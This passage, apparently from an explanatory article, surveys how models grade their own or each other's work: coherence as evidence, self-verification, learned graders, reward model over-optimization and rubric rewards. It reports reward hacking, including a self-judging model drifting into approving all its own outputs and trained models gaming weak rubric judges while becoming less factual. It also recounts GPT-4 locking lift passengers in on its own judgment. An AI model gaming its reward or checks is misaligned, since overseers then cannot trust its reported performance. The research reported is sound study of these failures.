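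| Guess (x = 1) | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Twice as likely to report a falsehood (x = 2) | 3.7% | 1.8% |

Coherence makes no difference if the witnesses are perfect or guessing. Between these extremes it helps, raising the probability from 30% to 53% in the second row. Bovens and Hartmann leave out witnesses who favour falsehoods, but the formula also applies to them, and in their case coherence makes the story less likely to be true. Independence matters just as much. If the second and third witnesses only repeat what the first one implies, there is only one report, and the probability drops from 53% to 22%.

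Even with good witnesses, no general ranking of stories by coherence can reliably show which story is more probable. In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann (2006) compare two sets of three claims, each with a 5% prior probability that all three are true. The probabilities that exactly one, two or three claims are false are 30%, 10% and 55% for the first set, and 20%, 70% and 5% for the second. If each claim is reported by a witness who is a tenth as likely to report it when it is false as when it is true, the probability that all three are true rises to 61% for the first set and 65% for the second. If the witnesses are less reliable, and half as likely to report a false claim as a true one, the order reverses, with 17% for the first set and 15% for the second. Whichever set someone calls more coherent, it is the less probable one at one of these two levels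 of reliability. Bovens and Hartmann conclude that some sets probably can't be ranked at all. The philosopher Erik Olsson reached a similar conclusion by a separate proof.

### One model as many witnesses

When a single model labels a set of claims, consistency among the labels is weaker evidence of truth than agreement among independent witnesses, because the labels all come from one network trained on one body of text. Suppose the model has learned the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains. It may then also accept that most of the brain is idle and that losing half of it would do little harm. These labels support each other because the model inferred them from the same error. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) adds to the problem by choosing each label in view of the others, which makes the labels even less independent.

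Millions of people wrote the model's training text, and many of them wrote about things they had seen or measured themselves. If claims learned from separate sources fit together, that is some evidence that they are true. But neither CCS nor ICM checks where the model learned a claim, so their scores do not distinguish agreement between separate sources from repetition of one source.

Reliability varies by subject too. A pretrained model is more likely to accept a right solution than a wrong one in school mathematics, which is the case in the second row of the table. It may be more likely to accept the false claim when the subject is a popular misconception, and a coherent set of labels then suggests that the labels are wrong. Developers have to check some of the labels against an outside source to find out which case applies.

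Contradictions are safer evidence than agreement because they require no assumptions about how the model reached its answers. If a model accepts both 14 and 15 as the answer to the same sum, at least one verdict is wrong. This probably helps explain why Shrivastava and colleagues found that, on GSM8K and Alpaca, training on the model's direct answers almost matched training on correct labels once they had removed the contradictions. A contradiction doesn't show which answer to drop, though. Their program keeps the one the model is most confident about, so if the model is more confident in 15 and the correct answer is 14, the correct solution enters the training data labeled false.

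## Models that grade their own work or each other's

A judge model can grade work without an answer key, a test or a second answer for comparison, so developers can use it on a proof written in ordinary language or a reply that has to meet several requirements. Some judges apply written principles that people dispute, but judges can make mistakes even on proofs, where mathematicians agree on the standard. Because a judge relies on what it learned in training, it can miss a mistake for the same reason that it or another model made it.

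### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a judge adds. A model f writes many outputs, a judge g scores them, and a rule turns each score into a weight w, such as 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one. The *generation-verification gap* is

gap(f, g) = (average true quality after weighting) − (average true quality before).

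When the same model generates and judges answers, the gap is how much more accurate its accepted answers are than all its sampled answers. This measures how much the model can improve by selecting among its own outputs. In one example, the problem is to find how much someone earns by babysitting for 50 minutes at $12 an hour. Three of five sampled answers correctly give $10, so accuracy is 60%. The model accepts two of these and also an answer of $8 that includes an invented bonus. Two of the three accepted answers are correct, so their accuracy is 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

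For a single task, the gap equals Cov(w, u) / E[w], where w is an output's weight and u is its true quality. The gap is positive exactly when better outputs tend to get higher weights. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, this means accepting a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. The outputs must also vary in quality, because selection can't improve a set of answers that are all right or all wrong.

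Song and colleagues measured the gap in Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had only been pre-trained. The smallest models gained nothing from judging their own answers to school mathematics problems. With the more reliable ways of asking for a verdict, larger models closed a larger share of the distance to a perfect score. On trivia questions, however, the gap was close to zero at every size. A model that never learned who wrote a song has little basis for judging a proposed name. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of the trivia questions correctly, and selecting among its answers changed this by less than one point.

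A gap did appear on sudoku, but only for the largest models. On 4 × 4 puzzles, selection raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B from 8.8% to about 26%. Versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing, because they couldn't reliably carry out a check that is easy in theory.

The gap also shrank when a model repeatedly trained on the answers it had accepted, falling almost to zero within two or three rounds. Given 128 attempts at each problem, the model found a right answer to fewer problems than it had at the start. It had probably failed to recognize some rare right answers and so stopped producing them.

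### From failed self-correction to habitual checking

In October 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had a model solve a problem, look for faults in its solution and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. Some earlier experiments had reported gains, but they used the correct answer to decide when to stop, which protected right answers from further changes.

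Reviewing a model's answers can improve accuracy only slightly when the model is usually right. Correcting every mistake GPT-4 makes would add 4.5 points, less than the 4.8 points lost if the review changed 5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

Models now do much of this checking while they solve a problem. Reinforcement learning on final answers rewards any habit that leads to more right answers, including rechecking a doubtful step. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". Such phrases appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek-R1 models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The models that use them often are also much better at solving the problems, though the phrases don't prove that a model corrected anything.

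When Lu and colleagues asked the newer models to judge their own finished answers separately, the judgments were almost useless for choosing among them. A likely explanation is that these models had already corrected the mistakes they could recognize. The 2023 result is therefore out of date as a claim about what models can do within one long solution, but it still describes what often happens when a model rechecks a finished answer.

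### DeepSeekMath-V2 and its human grades

A more ambitious approach is to train the judge. DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, writes proofs in ordinary language. No kernel can check such a proof, and a correct final answer doesn't show that the argument holds. The training had four main parts:

1. *A grader.* The team collected about 17,500 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A complete proof got 1, a generally sound one with minor gaps got 0.5, and one with a fatal error got 0. The grader wrote an analysis and a score s′, and earned 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the human score.
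2. *A check on the criticisms.* A grader can correctly give a bad proof 0 while inventing the error. Experts therefore also rated the grader's analyses, and a second checker learned from these ratings to judge whether the alleged faults were real and justified the score. Its verdict became a factor in the grader's reward.
3. *A generator that assesses itself.* The generator wrote a proof followed by its own assessment. Its reward was 0.76 times the grader's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the accuracy of the assessment.
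4. *Automatic labels.* As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find. The team ran many gradings of each new proof and had the second checker examine the criticisms. A proof with enough confirmed faults got a low score, and one with none got 1. Unclear cases went to experts or out of the dataset.

The third part rewards honest self-assessment. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0 if the generator presents it as complete, but 0.24 if the generator correctly explains why it fails. The generator earns more if it finds and repairs the fault before submitting the proof. It can't raise its reward just by overrating its proofs, because a separate grader decides whether the self-assessment is accurate.

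Training used two kinds of human grades, scores for proofs and ratings of the grader's criticisms. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced the human ones entirely. These labels were based on a standard that people had taught the grader, and they could repeat any mistake that the grader and the second checker shared.

DeepSeek reported that the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and, using many proofs and gradings per problem, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. These results are strong evidence that a learned grader can guide training on competition problems. Research mathematics is harder to grade, because the question may be unclear and nobody may know what a good answer looks like.

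### Training on solutions that the model approves

In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) use no human grades. A model writes eight solutions to each of many thousands of questions, then checks each one in three ways. It guesses the question from the solution and compares the guess with the original, looks for factual and logical errors, and judges whether the answer is correct. The model runs each check five times and rejects the solution if any run comes back negative. It then learns to imitate the solutions that pass.

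With Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, accuracy rose on all six final tests:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 59.3% | 69.3% |
| HMMT (mathematics) | 39.3% | 46.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.8% | 60.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (science) | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 45.1% | 49.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 37.5% | 41.9% |

The paper's average gains were 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in programming. Its abstract reports 16.7, 11.1 and 8.3 points because it adds together the gains on two tests in each subject. AIME and HMMT have 30 problems each, so a ten-point gain on either test means about three more solved problems. Gains for the 0.6B and 8B versions were mostly smaller, and the smallest model scored slightly lower on Humanity's Last Exam than before.

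Training the 4B model on all the solutions, without a filter, made it worse at programming than before training. In mathematics, a simpler filter that checked only whether the solution was correct gave an average gain of 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for the three-part filter. The three-part filter may have done better because it checks different things, or because it requires three times as many favourable votes.

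Lee and Liang also tried the filter without any training, by having the original model write and judge up to eight solutions to each test problem. This took up to 168 model calls per problem and raised the 4B model's scores by 8.7 points on AIME and 6.0 on HMMT. The trained model did slightly better with one call. Self-judgment thus helped a Qwen3 model considerably, although Lu and colleagues found only tiny gains. Lu and colleagues asked for only one verdict per solution and averaged over a wider range of tasks, and either difference could explain the discrepancy.

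The method uses no correct answers for training, but people collected the questions. Lee and Liang also used scores on other tests with known answers to choose which version of each trained model to keep. A developer without such tests would have to guess when to stop training.

### A judge that changes during training

Self-Verified Distillation judges all the solutions before training on them. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder case in which one model writes answers, judges them and keeps changing as it learns from the verdicts. The tasks are instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points, mentioning Paris and avoiding "travel". Another model turns each instruction into a checklist. The judge marks each item yes or no, and an answer that meets two of three requirements earns two-thirds of the reward.

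The checklist makes the judge's task easier. When GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave one verdict on a whole answer, it accepted 55% of the right answers and 29% of the wrong ones. When it judged each checklist item separately, it recognized 86% of the requirements that an answer met and wrongly approved 29% of those it didn't meet. The drawback is that an incomplete answer now earns partial credit.

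Dash and colleagues trained Cohere's model Command R7B and tested it on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check exactly:

| Source of the reward | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| A fixed copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| The model itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
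| GPT-OSS-20B | 500 | 84.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 85.0% |
| Exact rules | 500 | 88.9% |

Without safeguards, the model's scores for its own work kept rising while the work got worse. Dash and colleagues call this *always-yes collapse*. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes the answer y, and v(y) the probability that it approves y. The average reward is Σ p(y) · v(y). A small change in the network changes this sum by approximately

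Σ Δp(y) · v(y) + Σ p(y) · Δv(y).

The first term rises when the model writes more outputs that it approves, and the second rises when it approves more of the outputs it already writes. With a separate judge, v is fixed and the second term is zero. When one network both writes and judges, training can increase the reward through either term, and approving every output is easier than following instructions.

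To guard against this, the model also trains on checklist items whose correct verdicts are known and on its own recent answers where its votes clearly favoured one verdict. A penalty also discourages yes votes on answers that failed overall. Adding the recent answers raised the score from 75.6% to 76.3%, and taking eight votes per item instead of three raised it to 77.0%.

The stabilized run lasted only 100 steps, so it doesn't show that the safeguards would have held for the 400 steps in which the unprotected model collapsed. Using the fixed copy as the judge caused no collapse but also no improvement, whereas using a better outside judge added about 11 points. In this experiment, the main obstacle to self-grading was that the model was not a good enough judge.

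### Shared errors

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right and a judge accepts 95% of those. If it also accepts 20% of the wrong answers, about 92% of the accepted answers are right. If it tends to miss the same errors as the model and accepts 70% of the wrong answers, only 76% are. Both judges recognize right answers equally well, but the first raises the share of right answers by 22 points and the second by only 6.

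More votes help only with mistakes that vary from vote to vote. If a judge had an independent 20% chance of accepting a wrong answer each time, requiring five unanimous votes would let through about one wrong answer in 3,000. If the same 20% of wrong answers convinced the judge every time, five votes would still let through that 20%. Real judges fall between these two cases.

Lu and colleagues used 37 models and nine sets of problems to measure how much the relation between solver and judge matters. Their measure, *verifier gain*, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solver's accuracy. Gains were largest when the judge came from a different model family and smallest when models judged themselves. When acting as judges, models that were more accurate solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept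 them from other families.

Judges accepted more wrong answers when the text of their own solutions was more similar to the solver's, even when the two models came from different families. Further training for reasoning strengthened this pattern in Qwen models, making them better at judging other families' solutions but worse at judging their own.

Song and colleagues found that the same judge adds less as the solver gets stronger. In their tests, Qwen-2 72B as the judge raised the accuracy of a model with half a billion parameters by 24.9 points but its own by 2.4. When the small model judged the large one's answers, the large model's accuracy fell by 4.1 points. Better solvers' answers leave less to improve, which may explain part of the falling gain but can't explain all of it, because the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts doesn't have to rise when the solver improves. A strong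 solver's mistakes may, however, be harder for anyone to spot.

Lu and colleagues recommend using a capable judge that solves problems differently from the model being trained. This reduces shared errors but can't remove them, because most large models learn from overlapping collections of human text. It helps least with factual questions, where the judge must already know the answer.

### Over-optimization of a learned reward

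Even a good judge becomes less reliable as training searches for outputs that the judge scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the classic measurement of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to rate every output would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for human raters. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized outputs against a small model and measured how the large model's score changed.

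The small model's score kept rising. The large model's score rose, reached a peak and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fit the large model's score well:

- choosing the best of n samples: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

α describes how useful the small model is at first, and β describes how quickly its errors outweigh that usefulness. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the first curve peaks at d = 2.5, where the score has improved by 1.25, and the improvement falls back to zero at d = 5. Choosing the best of n samples gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak corresponds to the best of about 1,400 samples.

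Larger reward models and more training comparisons raised the peak and moved it further from the starting model. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping training earlier, and did not improve the score the large model gave at a given distance from the starting model. Real people might differ from a small reward model in more ways than the large model did, so the curves may be optimistic.

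Newer experiments by Song and colleagues show the same problem when a model simply chooses among its own answers in knockout tournaments. Each round generally helped less than the one before, because the surviving answers were increasingly those that exploited the judge's mistakes. When the model's probability for the word "Correct" was used as a score, raising the minimum score for acceptance helped only up to a point.

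The IFEval experiments are more encouraging, and their final scores come from exact rules rather than a model. With GPT-OSS-120B as a fixed judge, the score was 84.0% after 200 training steps and 85.0% after 500. If the score eventually peaks and declines, it had not clearly done so by then. Checklists may delay a peak by giving the judge narrow questions, but the experiment doesn't show where the peak would be.

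### Filtering synthetic data with an imperfect judge

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. Without selection, each generation can be worse than the last, a problem researchers call *model collapse*. *Beyond Model Collapse* (ICLR 2025) shows that selecting the text with a judge can prevent this, even if the judge makes many mistakes.

The theory covers a simple task with two possible labels. Let q be the share of synthetic labels that are right, φ the share of right ones that the judge keeps, and ψ the share of wrong ones that it keeps. With unlimited data, a simple classifier learns the correct rule if right labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering, that is, if

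q · φ > (1 − q) · ψ.

Suppose only 40% of the labels are right. A classifier trained on all of them learns the wrong rule. If a judge keeps 60% of the right labels and 30% of the wrong ones, the remaining data contain four right labels for every three wrong ones. The judge makes many mistakes, but a classifier trained on what remains learns the correct rule. In experiments, imperfect judges also prevented collapse in models that calculate the eigenvalues of matrices and in language models that summarize news.

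As with noisy tests and votes, this works only if the errors are scattered. If they follow a pattern that the classifier can represent, such as a wrong label for every example of one kind, the classifier will learn that pattern from more data. A language model that imitates whole solutions also copies individual mistakes. A model that imitated the accepted solutions perfectly would not become less accurate as long as the generation-verification gap was not negative.

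A model's answers can become less varied as well as less accurate. A developer who watches only the average score would miss a loss of variety like the one Song and colleagues found.

### What mathematicians found in Aletheia's solutions

Unsolved problems test a judge where nobody can look up the answer. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on the 700 problems that an online database of Paul Erdős's questions then listed as open. Aletheia includes a verifier that reads solutions in ordinary language, and it passed 212 of them as potentially correct. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what mathematicians found in the 200 on which they reached a definite verdict:

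| Human verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but only under an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two thirds of the approved solutions were wrong, but the verifier may still have been useful. If one in ten of the 700 solutions was technically correct, a verifier that accepts 90% of right solutions and 22% of wrong ones would produce roughly these numbers. The same verifier would look excellent on problems that the solver usually gets right. Nobody knows the real rates, because people did not grade the solutions that the verifier rejected.

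The 50 misreadings are a different kind of failure. Some of the problems were stated incorrectly in the database or in Erdős's own papers. More often, a technical term had several accepted meanings, and the team had not told Aletheia which one the database used. A verifier that reads the same text without that information can easily accept the same wrong meaning, and a formal proof wouldn't have helped.

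The 13 good answers needed further checks. Nine were to problems already solved in earlier publications. The other four seemed new, though two of them solved only part of a problem. The count of new solutions fell from nine to four as the team and outside experts searched the literature more thoroughly. People also did not always agree on whether a solution was correct. Of five mathematicians who graded one solution, four accepted it, while the fifth thought an important step lacked rigour, and discussion did not settle the matter.

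The verifier still saved a great deal of work by helping the team choose which solutions to read first, since they could not have read all 700. If they had relied on the verifier alone to decide what to announce, they would have announced 187 false or irrelevant claims along with 13 good ones.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many results came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

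OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on a construction from it. According to The Indian Express, 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts, or about 42%, had a main result with a formal proof in Lean. OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, the changes included repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and fixing one outdated citation.

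Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found them in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that outside experts found the error that led to the withdrawals. An OpenAI representative acknowledged that the company had released about half of the results without full verification.

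The three withdrawals and 14 revisions affected 2.4% of the manuscripts. That figure covers only the problems people found within days, so it isn't an estimate of the total. It also can't be compared with Aletheia's 68.5%, because mathematicians graded nearly all of Aletheia's approved solutions but have not done the same for OpenAI's. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the manuscripts without Lean proofs, which were the majority.

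Lean coverage also seems uneven. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A likely reason is that only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean, so a formal proof of a new result may first require formal proofs of many old ones. Feng and colleagues gave this explanation for why Aletheia used a verifier that reads ordinary language.

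## Criteria that people dispute or that are learned from them

People who compare two chatbot replies to a worried patient may agree on every fact and still prefer different replies. Before a computer can score such replies, someone has to write a criterion and a model has to interpret it. A change in the criterion or its interpretation can alter how the trained model behaves.

### Constitutional AI

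An early method of this kind came from Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human judgments about harm with a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution:

1. *Critique.* A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that invites harm, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The software then asks the model to say what is harmful about its answer, using a principle drawn at random.
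2. *Revision.* The model rewrites the answer to remove the harm. It repeats both steps until it has four revisions, and a pre-trained model learns to imitate them.
3. *Preference labels.* The resulting model writes two answers to each prompt. A feedback model reads one principle and gives the probability that each answer fits it better.
4. *Reinforcement learning.* A reward model learns from these labels, and training continues as in RLHF.

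Under one principle, the better reply is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers wrote 16 principles for each stage. They described their choices as ad hoc and thought a larger group should rewrite the principles for real use. Models applied the principles in 182,831 comparisons. People still supplied 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness and wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, so the method replaced human labels only for harm.

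Crowdworkers judged the new models less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm, but the comparison was not quite fair. When Anthropic collected those labels, it asked workers to pick the more harmless reply, which favoured evasions such as "I can't answer that". For the new tests, it told workers to prefer replies that explained their objections. Bai and colleagues suspect that the older models scored lower because they were tested on a different criterion from the one they were trained on. Some of the apparent advantage of AI labels therefore probably came from the researchers changing their minds about what a harmless reply should look like.

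Too much training led to harsh replies, or to stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. An advantage of written principles is that editing a sentence is much faster than collecting thousands of new labels.

### Public authors and model interpreters

Coyne points out that a representative body, rather than the designers, could write the principles, and a model would then extend that body's judgments. Anthropic tried something similar with the Collective Intelligence Project. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how about 1,000 American adults submitted over 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. One participant proposed that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations,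 and another that developers should not train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The developers turned statements with enough support into instructions of the form "Choose the response that is more X", but a model still decided what the instructions meant in each case.

A conversation He and colleagues had with GPT-4 shows how much that last step matters. They asked it to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm, but don't specify which harm counts for more. After a passenger mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple asked to go to the lobby, and GPT-4 locked them in. It later let them out, reasoning that further confinement might do more harm than good.

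Models also disagree about how to apply much longer documents. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models OpenAI's full specification of how its models should behave and asked them whether 5,000 replies complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, OpenAI's o3 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Two judges flagging replies at random at those rates would agree about 52% of the time, and these judges agreed about 72% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.42. The prompts deliberately set one value against another, so judges would probably agree more often on ordinary requests.

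At a parent's request, one reply provided a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The judge o3 accepted it because it contained no false statements, while Claude rated it unreliable because it left out two well-established theories. On a question about bank loans, o3 was stricter and required a disclaimer that Claude treated as unnecessary. A developer therefore can't correct for such differences by assuming that one judge is consistently stricter than the other.

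He et al. borrowed two remedies from law. They rewrote ambiguous rules, as a government agency might clarify a statute, and told the judges which method of interpretation to follow. Both remedies made a panel of models agree more often on 5,000 scenarios from real conversations. That makes the training signal less noisy, but the models may still agree on a reading that the rule's writers did not intend.

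### Rubrics as rewards

General principles say little about what a good answer to a particular medical question should contain. A *rubric* is a checklist for a single prompt, like those that Dash and colleagues used for instructions with several requirements. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the judge's verdicts on the items carry different weights, and the reward is

r = Σ w_j · c_j / Σ w_j,

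where c_j is 1 if the reply meets item j and 0 if not, and w_j is the item's weight. An answer key is the special case with only one item. In a variant that worked better overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10.

Language models wrote the training rubrics, usually from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini interpreted them. Gunjal and colleagues then tested their models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics by physicians. The table compares several rewards on 1,000 of these conversations, which they kept out of training:

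| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score from 1 to 10, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A published example shows how easily mistakes enter such rubrics. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A dosing formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The last of the rubric's seven items should penalize an answer that ignores this risk, but it is worded as a description of the mistake ("Does not mention the risks"), and the scoring formula above adds points for every item that a reply meets. Applied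 literally, the item gives 17% of the reward to an answer that recommends the full dose without a warning. A chemistry question in the same paper is about "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", and its rubric rewards an explanation of how immulcifiers work. A judge that scores the whole reply may be less affected by such errors, which could be one reason that variant did better.

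### Gains that other judges do not confirm

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways this training can fail. The judge may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may omit something important. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), then had a panel of three frontier models apply the same rubrics to the same answers.

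Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the items for which the model had just begun to earn credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The weak judge often gave credit to answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, implied something without stating it, or merely mentioned the right topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but about a seventh as often.

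A developer without an expensive panel could use another measure to detect when training is going wrong. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much less probable the same answers are without the rubric. This difference shrinks as training teaches the model to follow the rubrics unprompted. In all four runs, the difference reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the weak judge's scores kept rising.

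A strong judge did not solve the second problem. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. It is easier to list what an answer should mention than to list every way it can mislead. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded a reply for containing something, and only 8.6% went to avoiding faults or getting facts right.

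People could reasonably disagree about whether to prefer a complete answer or a short one, and the judges without rubrics are still models with their own biases. A rise in false statements is harder to defend as a matter of taste. The result also casts doubt on the HealthBench gains in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to train their models and to grade them, and about three quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also rewards content for being present. Their 7% relative gain on multiple-choice science questions is smaller but more convincing, because an answer key determines the score.

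Several groups have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some items at random in each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts. To detect hacking, *Rubric Dropout* compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family. A constant bias in either judge would not widen the gap between their scores, so a growing gap is a warning sign. But the gap may also grow because the stronger judge's bias affects its scores more as the answers change. If it gives long answers lower scores, for example, its scores will fall as answers get longer, even if they are no worse.

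### Changing the author or the judge

Rubrics written by humans are not reliably better than those written by models. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) found that training on human-written rubrics beat training on synthetic ones on seven of nine measures. In *Writer-R1* (2026), rubrics written by the model Kimi-K2 led to slightly better writing than human-curated ones, for example 0.809 compared with 0.803 for DeepSeek-V3. When Gunjal and colleagues had six models write medical rubrics without reference answers, models trained on those rubrics scored between 31.1% and 34.2%. With reference answers, the score for o3-mini's rubrics rose from 32.4% to 35.9%. Expert information seems to have mattered more than who wrote the rubric.

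A model's measured improvement can be smaller when a different judge grades it. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that a model's rubric score rose by 0.039 after training, using the same judge as in training. With a different judge, the rise was only 0.023, too small to rule out chance. However, the second judge graded new answers, so some of the difference may come from the answers rather than the judge.

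Adding a rubric can reverse a model's verdict. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) describes a model that placed the Israeli party Likud at +4 on an axis of liberal democracy, then moved it to −3 once a rubric specified that the axis also covered how a party uses power. Rubrics made different models agree more, but as the paper acknowledges, this may be because the rubric gave them all the same starting point, not because they had found the right position. Developers can check a rubric's results against human verdicts where these are available. In *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), a rubric raised a reward model's agreement with people's choices between sets of search results from 68.7% to 79.3%. Removing the items about faults lowered agreement by 6.5 points, more than any other removal. Agreement with those people is good evidence if the aim is to please similar users, but it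 can't show that their preferences were wise.

### A candid reply or a calm one

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A candid reply tells him to see a doctor now because he may have depression, diabetes or even a brain tumour. A calm reply also sends him to a doctor, but says only that the doctor will surely make him feel better soon. A rule to be candid and a rule to avoid distress favour different replies.

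Suppose a judge gives candour a weight of 5 and calm a weight of 3. The candid reply then scores 5/8 and the calm one 3/8. If a model starts by giving each reply half the time, and β is 0.1 in the first section's formula, training multiplies the odds of the candid reply by e^2.5, or about 12. The model then gives the candid reply 92% of the time. If the judge swaps the weights, the model gives the calm reply 92% of the time.

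Each version of the judge can give the same verdict whenever it sees the same pair, in either order, and apply its ranking to ten thousand similar questions without contradicting itself. Checking for contradictions would then find none in either set of labels. Repeated votes from a judge would show which ranking it uses but give no reason to prefer that ranking.

The facts can reduce the conflict between the two rules. Tiredness is much more likely to come from poor sleep or stress than from serious illness, so a third reply could say this, recommend a check-up and satisfy both rules fairly well. But if a scan has already found a tumour, no accurate wording will be comfortable. Someone then has to decide how much the patient hears and when, and the patient has a strong claim to make that decision.

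Buyl and colleagues call the freedom to make such choices *alignment discretion*. In two datasets of human safety judgments, they found that annotators had much discretion and often used it arbitrarily. Reward models trained on these judgments could copy people's priorities closely, but GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without such training, ranked the principles quite differently from people. A developer who replaces annotators with one of these models therefore changes the priorities, even if the written principles stay the same.

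### The problem of the criterion

Around the second century AD, the Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus described a more general form of this difficulty, which philosophers call *the problem of the criterion*. To settle a dispute about the right standard of truth, people need a standard they accept, but they can't accept one until they have settled the dispute. If they justify the standard by another one, they need a third to justify that, and so on, and if they justify it by itself, they argue in a circle. In the 1970s, Roderick Chisholm framed the problem as two questions, what we know and how we decide whether we know something, each of which seems to need an answer to the other first.

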